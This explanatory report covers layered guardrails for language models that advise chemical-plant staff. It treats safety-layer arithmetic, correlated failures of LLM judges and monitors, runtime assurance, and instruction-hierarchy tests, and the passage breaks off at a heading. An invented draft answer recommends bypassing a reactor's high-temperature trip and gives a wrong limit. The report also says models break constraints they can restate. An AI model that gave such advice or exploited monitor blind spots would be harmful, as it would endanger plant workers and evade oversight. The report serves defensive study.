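# Layered guardrails for language models that advise on process safety: prompt constraints, output filters and source-consistency checks

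## What these tools do and where the guardrails sit

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from plants that handle hazardous materials. Some chemical, refining and energy companies now use or test language models to support it. These tools recommend actions to people but do not carry them out. For example, a shift supervisor or an engineer might ask about a past accident or an odd reading. The answer can be wrong, so developers add guardrails, which are safeguards that prevent, catch or correct unsafe output. The main kinds are instructions in the prompt, filters on the finished answer, and checks of the answer against the documents it draws on.

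### Process safety and incident records

The best-known failure of process safety is the 1984 gas release in Bhopal, India. Just after midnight on 3 December, water contaminated a storage tank of methyl isocyanate, and the gas that escaped killed more than 3,000 people and injured over 100,000. These figures come from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2025), a not-for-profit membership body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

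A more ordinary hazard is the runaway reaction. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and the plant has to remove it as fast as the reaction produces it. According to Gyenes and Carson's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, if cooling fails at reaction temperature, the unreacted material may react at an uncontrollable rate, proportional to how much is left, and the pressure can burst the vessel. The heat can also start a second reaction, a decomposition, which raises the temperature further. An explosion of this type killed four people and injured 32 at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007, according to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). Investigators cited in that report judged that an inadequate cooling system was the likely cause.

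Plants have several defences against a runaway. The most relevant here is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses independent sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. One of its functions is a high-temperature trip, which might shut off the feed or open the emergency cooling when the temperature passes a set point, without waiting for an operator. The reactor that exploded at a Morton International dye plant in New Jersey in 1998 had no temperature alarm and no automatic shutdown. Gyenes and Carson write that operators there adjusted steam and cooling water by hand, relying on experience, and that the working temperature was 150 °C, with decomposition starting at 195 °C.

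An incident record is a written account of an accident or near miss, with its causes and lessons, in a company or public database. The safety engineer Trevor Kletz gave the usual argument for keeping these records: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory, and they move on." *Learning lessons from major incidents*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), quotes him in support of systematic recording and retrieval. Public collections vary considerably in depth and coverage, and a tool that searches them inherits those differences.

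The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) publishes long reports on individual accidents. It issues recommendations, not citations or fines. Since 1998 it has sent investigators to more than 180 incidents and made 1,025 recommendations, according to CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). It is unclear whether the collection will keep growing. The President's budget would end the agency's funding, according to CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. However, a House committee voted in June 2026 to give it $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

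EU member states must report major accidents to the eMARS database if they occur at sites covered by the Seveso Directive, the EU law on establishments with dangerous substances. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB), which built up the database, leaves out company names and locations so that authorities and operators will be candid. It warns that reports take about three years to complete and vary considerably in detail. The European Environment Agency took over responsibility for the database in January 2026.

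France's ARIA database is much larger, with more than 66,000 events, about 7,000 of them abroad. BARPI, the bureau in the French environment ministry that runs ARIA, says in its *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026) that the collection is not exhaustive. For accidents at regulated industrial and farming sites, BARPI could identify the direct failure in 70 to 86 per cent of cases in each year from 2014 to 2025, but the root causes, such as weak training or poor hazard identification, for only 35 per cent of the 2025 accidents. A search of ARIA will therefore often find the direct failure but less often the root causes.

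One ARIA record describes a styrene/acrylonitrile reaction in a plastics plant, during which the temperature in a 75 m³ reactor climbed to 125 °C. The cooling tower's pool was nearly empty. Following the emergency procedure, operators added three 2 m³ loads of cold water to try to bring the reactor down to 121 °C, but each load lowered the temperature by only 0.7 °C. They then added an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction, and emptied 65 tonnes of the mixture into a dump tank. By then the reactor was at 140 °C and 5.2 bar. The emergency was caused by deposits on two level sensors outside the reactor, which had kept the make-up water valve shut and the control-room alarm silent. The record describes the failed remedy and the measures that ended the emergency only a sentence apart, and its temperatures apply to that process alone, so a careless extract could easily carry over the wrong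 part.

### The questions people ask

Most incident databases consist largely of free narrative, which is hard to analyse systematically, as *From incident narratives to actionable controls* points out for the iron and steel industry. Much of the appeal of language models is that they can help with this. Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Operations*, worked with managers of high-pressure gas plants in Japan and found that staff want to know which equipment, substances and processes a report concerns, what caused what, and which earlier incidents resemble it. *Enhancing Process Safety through Chatbots* covers broader uses, including hazard analysis, compliance with standards and incident investigation. Parham (2026), in *Safety System Complexity*, describes a system that links incident reports with piping diagrams, equipment registers and hazard studies, and answers operators'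 questions as they make decisions.

Even experts find it hard to judge whether two incidents are similar. Inoue and colleagues had three specialists label reports by type of gas, cause, result, time from cause to effect, and operating state, and counted two incidents as similar when their labels overlapped. On a sample of 100 reports, the specialists' agreement was 0.541 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. None of the five labels records the chemistry of the reaction, so two incidents could score as very similar and still need opposite remedies.

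### From question to answer

In this invented case, a supervisor runs a reactor in which one ingredient flows slowly into another and the reaction releases heat. The flow of cooling water has been falling for ten minutes, and she asks the advisory tool what to do.

The system first uses her question to search a document collection, then gives the passages it finds to the model as material for the answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers prepare the collection in advance. For *ChatSOS*, for instance, Tang, Chen and Chu (2024) cut 117 reports on explosions in China into segments and turned each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When she asks her question, the system turns it into an embedding too and picks the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, *a*·*b* /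 (|*a*||*b*|) for two embeddings *a* and *b*, which approaches 1 as their directions converge.

Formal accident reports have separate sections for summary, causes and outcome, and search works less well when the developer treats them as one block, according to *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), which deals with shipping tribunals. The same presumably applies to a chemical accident report with a long section on causes and a short one on the emergency response.

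Next the system assembles the prompt. In slightly simplified notation from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the model receives *x*′ = *T*(*x*, *R*(*x*)), where *x* is the supervisor's question, *R*(*x*) is the set of passages the search returned, and *T* is the template that joins them. The template usually also holds the developer's standing instructions. The model then samples its answer *y* from a probability distribution over possible responses, so asking the same question twice can produce different advice.

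Developers adopted retrieval partly to reduce hallucination, according to *MolSafeEval* (2026). PSM Report's *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, a newsletter piece by a process-safety writer, defines hallucination as output that sounds fluent and plausible "but is false, unsupported, or logically inconsistent". However, Damarla (2026) warns in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* that retrieved passages added to the prompt may confuse the model if they are irrelevant or contradict one another, and that a wrong answer may then mislead operators.

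The draft passes through a filter and is then compared with the retrieved records before it reaches the supervisor. Some designs reverse these two checks or run them in parallel. The supervisor then reads the advice and decides. *HARNESS* (2025), a design for high-risk US Department of Energy sites, assigns retrieval, reasoning, validation and human feedback to separate components.

### The three guardrails

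A *prompt constraint* is a written instruction that limits what the model may recommend or how it may answer. The system includes it when assembling the prompt, before the model generates an answer. Examples are "Do not recommend disabling a safety device" and "Answer only from the records supplied." *ChatSOS* (2023), an earlier paper on the system that Tang and colleagues describe, used a prompt template to guard against hallucination. No separate program enforces a prompt constraint, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

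An *output filter* is a check on the finished answer that blocks, edits or flags unsafe recommendations before the user sees them. It can be a simple list of banned phrases, a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories) or an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's output). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* gives the basic definition of such a filter as a function that takes the question and the response and returns either "safe" or "unsafe".

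A *source-consistency check* tests whether the retrieved records support the statements in the answer. It too acts after generation, but it also needs the records as input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a tool with a roughly similar check, which computes the cosine similarity between the answer and the retrieved passages. An earlier check, at the search stage, rejects the question if its average similarity to the passages falls below 0.3. The purpose in that case was to keep the tool on the subject of railways, which is a much weaker requirement than having the text support the answer.

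All of these can err in two ways: they can let bad advice through, or they can raise a false alarm and stop sound advice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) offers a proof that some such error is unavoidable for certain rules. If a model can output any string of text, a guard that makes neither error exists only when the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. A ban on the word "bypass" is decidable, but idealised rules that judge an output by its truth, or by what it does when run as a program, are not. The same limit applies to a guard that is itself a language model. The theorem gives no error rates, though, and the paper states that guardrails may still be useful. Their practical value to a plant depends on how often each error occurs and on which kinds of advice.

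### Harmful requests and wrong advice

Developers designed most general-purpose guardrails to stop a model from complying when a user asks for something harmful, such as a recipe for a poison. The supervisor has a different problem. These guardrails are meant to detect harmful requests or replies, and they are usually trained on harmful content.

The main concern with advisory tools is wrong advice to a well-meaning user. The supervisor's question is not suspicious, and the reply will be polite, on topic and full of ordinary plant vocabulary, but one wrong number may make it dangerous. A filter's high score at refusing requests for poison is therefore weak evidence that it will stop bad advice about a reactor. *AI and Process Safety* collected errors and gaps from an engineer's own trials of AI on process-safety problems. It advised caution, especially for less experienced staff, who are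 presumably least able to spot the mistakes.

### A draft answer with four faults

In the invented case, the search returns two records. In the first, from a sister plant with the same chemistry, the instruction for a cooling water failure is to stop the feed at once and keep the reactor below 80 °C. The second comes from a plant with different chemistry, where operators regained control by adding cold water to the reactor. One of the ingredients in the supervisor's reactor reacts violently with water. The model's draft is clear and confidently worded, and it cites both records, but it has four faults.

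1. **It advises bypassing the high-temperature trip**, so that a short peak will not shut down the batch. This removes the automatic protection just as the cooling is failing. The idea may not even sound strange to her: PSM Report gives "we always bypass that trip at startup" as an example of the informal practices to look for when reading incident reports.

2. **It gives a limit of 90 °C, where the cited record has 80 °C.** The citation points to the right document and the number is wrong. Most heat-releasing reactions speed up as the temperature rises, so the extra ten degrees shrink the time left to act.

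3. **It accurately quotes a remedy from the plant with different chemistry.** The cold water did work there, and the quotation is faithful. Remedies do not travel well between reactions, and even cooling itself can be the wrong move. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* recounts an accident in which a reactor exploded and its top landed about 150 metres away. If a batch gets too cold, the reaction slows and unreacted material accumulates; once the temperature rises again, that material can release more heat than the cooling system can remove.

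4. **It omits the record's instruction to stop the feed.** While the feed runs, fresh material keeps entering a reactor that is losing its cooling, and the amount available for a runaway can grow. The supervisor has no way of noticing the gap from the draft alone. She would have to open the first record and read it herself, with the temperature rising.

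## What safety engineering says about stacking layers

The usual argument for using several guardrails is that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers often illustrate this with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese metaphor. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each has holes. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's metaphor open and close at random, and harm follows when they all line up.

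*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes the two types of holes Reason identified. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers, such as the supervisor misreading a correct answer. Latent failures are problems such as poor management decisions or flawed design. If nobody told the developers that one of her ingredients reacts with water, that latent failure may leave holes in several slices at once.

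Stacked layers give more protection when their failures are independent than when they coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent, ten times that of the single technique.

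### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers quantify safety layers using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The method is more than 30 years old and came into general use with a 2001 textbook, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), which presents lessons from two of the method's originators. An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often its cause occurs, how likely each protection layer is to fail, and how severe the consequences would be. AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* describes the rules for making and combining these estimates as conservative.

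A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. In the simplest version of LOPA, the frequency of the accident is

*f* = *f*₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where *f*₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, the thing that starts the scenario. Suppose cooling water fails at the supervisor's reactor once in ten years, the operators' response to the alarm fails one time in ten, and the high-temperature trip fails one time in a hundred. The calculated frequency of a runaway is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

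This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so LOPA gives credit only to independent protection layers, which are safeguards that work regardless of what caused the hazard or whether other safeguards have failed. Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer* requires that a safeguard be effective at preventing the consequence, that it be independent of the initiating event and of the components of any other layer already counted, and that someone be able to audit its claimed performance.

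GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies similar tests to a low-level alarm on a vessel whose level controller might fail, and counts the alarm, together with an operator's response, as an independent protection layer (IPL). The alarm has its own connections to the process and its own control hardware. It measures the relevant hazard, staff can inspect it routinely, and it is available at least 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.1. Primatech, however, warns that analysts often make mistakes when deciding whether a safeguard qualifies as an IPL, and that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario but not for another.

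### Testing the guardrails against the criteria

For an advisory tool, the scenario might be that the model drafts unsafe advice and the supervisor follows it. The unsafe draft would then be the initiating event.

A prompt constraint fails the independence test. It acts inside the model that writes the draft, so whatever confusion produces the bad advice can also make the instruction fail. An analyst could still give it some credit, most naturally in *f*₀, because a good instruction may mean fewer bad drafts, but it cannot stop a bad draft once one exists. Auditing the constraint also takes more than reading the instruction, because its effect depends on the model that receives it, and that model can change without notice. When Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, sent 112 batches of test cases to one model, an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only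 trace of the switch was a field in the log of each call.

An output filter that uses a list of banned phrases is separate from the model and easy to inspect. It would block the advice to bypass the trip if the draft used a listed phrase, but it would not catch the 90 °C limit. A filter that compares temperatures with a table of approved limits would catch it, provided the plant maintains such a table. An LLM judge can catch a wider range of faults, but developers have to measure whether it fails independently of the model that wrote the draft.

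The source-consistency check would probably catch the 90 °C limit, because the cited record gives 80 °C. It would not catch the cold-water remedy, because the record from the other plant fully supports it. It would probably also fail to detect that the instruction to stop the feed is missing, because it checks only the statements that appear in an answer. The check and the answer also share a component, since both rely on the same retrieved records.

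None of the three guardrails would therefore qualify as an independent protection layer against all four faults. Some might qualify against one of them, if a developer could show a PFD. AIChE offers a book of guidance on choosing these values for physical safeguards, but there seems to be nothing comparable for guardrails around advisory tools. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that such numbers can be estimated yet. Conventional risk analysis computes total risk as *R* = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*, the sum over all possible events of frequency times consequence, and they argue that systems built on language models are too new and complex for anyone to list the events. They recommend strategies that need no probabilities, such as combining filters of different kinds, though they expect better data to make the quantitative approach more useful later.

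The advice to bypass the trip also undermines the plant's LOPA. If the supervisor followed it every time the cooling failed, the trip's PFD would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the calculated runaway frequency would rise from once in 10,000 years to once in 100. Her response to the alarm is another protection layer, and the same bad answer is guiding it, so the advisory tool has become a common cause of failure for two layers that the analyst counted as independent. The company's controls on bypassing under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems, may still stop her.

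### The arithmetic

Suppose each of three guardrails misses 10 per cent of unsafe answers. If the misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of unsafe answers (0.1³ = 0.001) get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies miss rates in the same way for defences around generative systems, also assuming independence, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

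Reliability engineers often correct for common-cause failure, where one fault defeats several safeguards at once, with the beta-factor model. It splits each layer's failure probability *q* into a shared part, *βq*, which takes out every layer together, and an independent part, (1 − *β*)*q*. For *n* identical layers, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

*P* = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ

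If a fifth of each guardrail's misses have a shared cause, *β* = 0.2 and three layers together miss 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.08)³ = 0.0205, or about 2 per cent, of unsafe answers. This is about twenty times the rate for independent layers.

| Number of layers | Unsafe answers missed, independent | Unsafe answers missed, *β* = 0.2 | Sound answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
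| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 18.5% |

When layers share a cause of failure, the second layer provides most of the benefit and the fourth adds almost nothing. Halving *β* to 0.1 would cut the leak through three layers to about 1.1 per cent, a reduction that adding more layers of the same kind could not achieve. Even a *β* of 0.01 would roughly double the leak, from 0.1 per cent with no shared cause to 0.2 per cent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) similarly concludes that when two barriers have small independent failure probabilities, even a comparatively small common cause can dominate the total.

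False alarms, however, accumulate as layers are added, because any one guardrail can stop an answer. The last column of the table assumes that false alarms are independent, so three layers that each stop 5 per cent of sound answers together stop 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent. Overlap would reduce this total, to 5 per cent if all three guardrails stopped exactly the same sound answers.

How much this matters depends on how rare unsafe answers are. If 20 of 1,000 drafts were unsafe, three guardrails with *β* = 0.2 would stop nearly all of the 20, but also about 140 sound ones. Seven out of eight interventions would be false alarms, and some would withhold correct advice while a reactor was heating up. A guardrail's false-alarm rate is also not fixed. In Yang's tests, a judge recorded as the same model version wrongly objected to 6 of 379 acceptable actions in one round and to 76 in another, after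 changes in how the test delivered the cases.

### What the layers share

The layers of an advisory tool are likely to share at least three causes of failure. The most obvious is that one model both writes the answer and judges it, so the error that made 90 °C look right in the draft also makes it look right on review. Another is a search that returns the wrong plant's record, and a third is a mistake in the record itself. In either of these two cases, the answer and the source-consistency check will agree and both be wrong, however good the model is.

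The remaining one is the development team. The same few people may write the prompt, the filter rules and the test questions, and a hazard that none of them thought of will be missing from all three. One example is Yang's rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns for blocking dangerous actions by software agents. It missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions in each of two test collections, but its developers had tuned it on one and patched it after failures on the other. In a third collection, on cloud computing and related subjects that the rules did not target, it missed 52.9 per cent.

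Most published measurements concern errors that different language models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The average was 60 per cent for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. For 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better models will not remove the problem by themselves.

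Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company or family. This is a fairly direct warning against having a model approve its own advice or that of a closely related model.

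Voting among models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Multiple-choice questions are some way from checking advice against a record. Closer to that task is textual entailment, where a judge decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 such items to nine models from seven families and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The formula for the number of effective votes is

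*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation the formula has a ceiling of about 2.6, however many judges one adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for judges whose errors are positively correlated.

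All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, and checks of plant records may be less ambiguous. Still, on this evidence, a developer would be wrong to treat agreement between several judges as near-certainty.

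Yang's experiment is the most relevant to stacking because it compares guardrails of different kinds. Yang ran 560 actions that should have been blocked through the rule layer and several LLM judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but they did so in 5.2 per cent, or 29 actions. Adding a third judge from the same vendor reduced the 29 only to 26. The rule layer alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either of those two judges. Combined with one of them, however, it missed only 7 actions, or 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

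The beta-factor formula gives a *β* of about 0.46 for the two judges, more than double the 0.2 assumed in the table. Using judges from different vendors did not clearly help. A rule layer's score in isolation was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. An extra pack of rules reduced the layer's misses by a fifth, but every stack of three judges let through exactly the same actions with the improved rules as with the old ones.

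This evidence is limited because Yang tested commands and other actions by software agents, which are much easier to match with patterns than a paragraph of advice about a reactor. Yang also detected no coupling between rules and judges, but the statistical test could not establish that they were independent. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most of the dangerous cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete coupling and independence.

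It is also unclear why judges fail together. Some cases may be hard for everyone. Difficulty accounts for between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures in Yang's data, depending on how it is measured. Kohli, who measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, could attribute only 6.8 per cent of the panel's main shortfall to it. The remedy matters more to a developer than the cause, and the best-supported remedy at present is to combine different mechanisms that each work well in the plant's own field.

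### An untrusted model behind a trusted checker

Control engineers use a method called runtime assurance to operate components that they cannot verify. In a standard form of it, the Simplex architecture, a sophisticated controller that performs well but is too complicated to prove safe is paired with a much simpler, verified controller. A monitor compares the state of the machine with a boundary within which the simple controller can still recover. The sophisticated controller runs as long as the state stays well inside that boundary, and the monitor switches control to the simple one if the state gets too close. The safety argument therefore depends only on the monitor and the simple controller.

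The monitor in a Simplex design compares a few measured quantities with a known boundary. Free-text advice has no such boundary, so developers of advisory tools can't assume that a good enough guardrail would let them use any language model, however unreliable. Whether "add cold water" is safe depends on the chemistry, the state of the batch and what else the answer says or leaves out. A checker that could settle this for any possible answer would need enough knowledge of the plant to generate the advice itself, and the language model would then add little beyond the wording.

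One reply is to let the tool choose only from a list of approved actions for each reactor, with equipment names and numbers in fixed fields, so that ordinary code can check the whole answer. The code would reject bypassing the trip and adding water, which are not on the list for this reactor, and 90 °C, which exceeds the stored limit. It could also require "stop the feed" in any answer about a loss of cooling. This deals with all four faults, but only because someone worked out the right response beforehand. The tool becomes something like a searchable emergency procedure, and is much less useful in unforeseen situations, where people might most want help.

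Simplex also needs a safe fallback. Gutfraind and Bier suggest that when something looks wrong, the software could go into a safe state "such as human intervention". That works for a tool that can wait, but here the supervisor asking the question is the human who would intervene, and her cooling water is still falling. A sensible fallback might be to show her the site's written emergency procedure instead of the blocked draft, because the procedure does not depend on the model.

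### Hazard analysis of the tool itself

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that restricts a language model in a similar way, though for engineers at their desks. It drafts hazard analyses using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is based on the idea that many accidents happen while every component is working as designed, because the components interact unsafely. An analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then examines every control action in the system. The action might be missing, unsafe when given, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or applied too long. Each unsafe case leads to a safety constraint.

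In this tool, ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why the slot does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. Eight further checks in code then examine the result, for example by flagging vague words such as "adequate" and comparing cited standards with a reference list. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block. These checks mostly concern form, so a temperature limit that is precise and properly attributed can pass them and still be wrong.

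Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself, which they call meta-STPA. They treated the model, the code checks, the voting between models, the export block and the engineer on call as controllers that could each act unsafely. The hazards they found were mostly in the machinery around the model:

- a call to the model that nobody logs;
- instructions or model versions that change between runs without anyone noticing;
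- a report that goes out by email with errors unresolved;
- a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis;
- a vote that reports total disagreement only because two models gave the same item different names.

They derived eight governance rules from these hazards. The rules include keeping audit logs, fixing model versions and treating outside text as untrusted. Stacking more filters would not address most of these hazards. For example, an unnoticed model change could alter both the model that writes the answer and the model that judges it on the same day.

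They also had language models repeat the analysis on the tool's own description. A strong pair of models recovered all eight rules, while a weaker pair recovered only three. The strong pair also recovered all eight from the description of a different tool, for reviewing code. However, the team counted a rule as recovered if certain keywords appeared in the text. This count agreed only moderately with an LLM judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 1 is full agreement). Stronger instructions had earlier seemed to bring out more of the rules, but that effect disappeared when the team reran the test under controlled settings.

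A separate experiment tested the instructions in the tool's prompt on 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a standard or claiming too much certainty. The mean safety score was 1.03 out of 2 with no instructions, 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 instructions specific to hazard analysis. Adding the eight governance rules to the prompt made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because they concern logging and version control. Tetteh and colleagues wrote the scoring rubric, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the answers.

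## Tests of instructions in the prompt

Tetteh and colleagues' instructions for hazard analysis made their tool's answers much safer, so prompt constraints can change what a model writes. Most other tests use everyday writing tasks instead of plant questions, but they are still useful because they measure what happens when the number of rules increases, conversations grow long or other text in the prompt contradicts the rules.

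### A specimen prompt

A prompt for an advisory tool can hold several kinds of constraint. Scope limits keep the model to one plant or topic, and forbidden recommendations name advice it must never give. A duty to cite ties each statement to a record. Other rules tell the model when to say "I don't know" or refer the user to a person, and a fixed format puts the same information in the same place every time. For the supervisor's reactor, the prompt might read:

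> You advise shift staff on abnormal conditions in reactor R-2. One of its ingredients reacts violently with water.
>
> 1. Answer only questions about R-2 and its feed, cooling and relief systems.
> 2. Never recommend bypassing, disabling or delaying a trip or an alarm.
> 3. Copy every temperature, pressure and quantity exactly from a supplied record, and name the record beside it.
> 4. Recommend a remedy only if the record describes the same chemistry as R-2.
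> 5. Include every immediate action that the record gives for this condition.
> 6. If the records do not settle the question, write "The records do not cover this" and refer the user to the site emergency procedure and the duty process engineer.
> 7. Answer under these headings: Feed, Cooling, Temperature limit, Sources.

This prompt reflects hindsight, since a developer who had not thought about incompatible chemistry would not have written rule 4 or the sentence about water. Rule 7 is more useful than it looks, because a blank under "Feed" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

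### Influence without enforcement

Rule 2 shifts the probabilities from which the model samples its answer. This makes the model less likely, perhaps far less likely, to recommend a bypass, but it could still do so.

A model can also break a rule it can recite. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, then asked them over six turns to make their proposals more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate call to have the model restate the constraints. The models restated them almost perfectly, but many of their proposals still departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

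The measured rate of departures from the constraints depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 gave every model a higher rate than Opus did, and most of the departures that Opus found stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. But human raters found outright violations in 36.6 per cent of the proposals they read from the pressured runs, compared with 7.7 per cent of those written in a single turn. A developer therefore learns little by asking the model whether it has understood the rules.

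### Ranking the instructions

Some model developers train their models to rank instructions by source. *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), uses the order system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the model's provider and the developer message from whoever builds the application. Tool messages, such as search results, have the lowest rank.

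They define the ranking as a series of narrowing sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *Cᵢ* the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if that intersection is not empty, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the supervisor asked how to hold off the trip for ten minutes, any answer that gave her what she wanted would break rule 2, so the model should disregard her request. An instruction's rank depends on the role of the message it appears in, so retrieved passages that a developer pastes into the user's message presumably get the user's rank.

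To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks that code could mark, while another model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with them. They rewarded GPT-5-Mini when it followed the higher-ranked instruction. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The training had small drawbacks. For instance, a score for how well users liked the replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes several other training sets for the same purpose.

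Training of this kind strengthens the influence of the system prompt, but models differ widely in how well they learn the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations indicated which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent, though this was tested on only four conflicts.

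*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides the broadest measurements. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of its conflicts with the user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6 per cent of conflicts with text returned by a tool. Overall scores varied widely by model, from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent.

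The type of rule mattered too. When the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models kept to limits on topic and stance 93.8 per cent of the time, but followed rules to retain certain details from a record only 68.7 per cent of the time. The requirement to retain details is fairly close to rule 5. Indirect requests, which would break a rule without mentioning it, were slightly harder for the models than direct ones.

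Adding firmer clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. A version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0 per cent, though responses had to meet two requirements to pass. Warnings about text from tools raised compliance in that setting from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent, but the effect varied by model. Two models that both started at about 31 per cent ended at 88.9 and 35.2 per cent. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that simply stating the ranking of instructions in the prompt brought little benefit on IHEval, an earlier benchmark from 2025. A developer would have to test any such wording on the model the plant will use.

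Ranking instructions only settles conflicts between them, and the supervisor's question about falling cooling water does not conflict with any of the seven rules. When nothing conflicted with the system prompt, the models McCauley and colleagues tested passed 96.6 per cent of the checks. That figure is probably the better guide to her case, but the checks were for ordinary tasks, and even on those about one answer in thirty failed.

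### More rules, more failures

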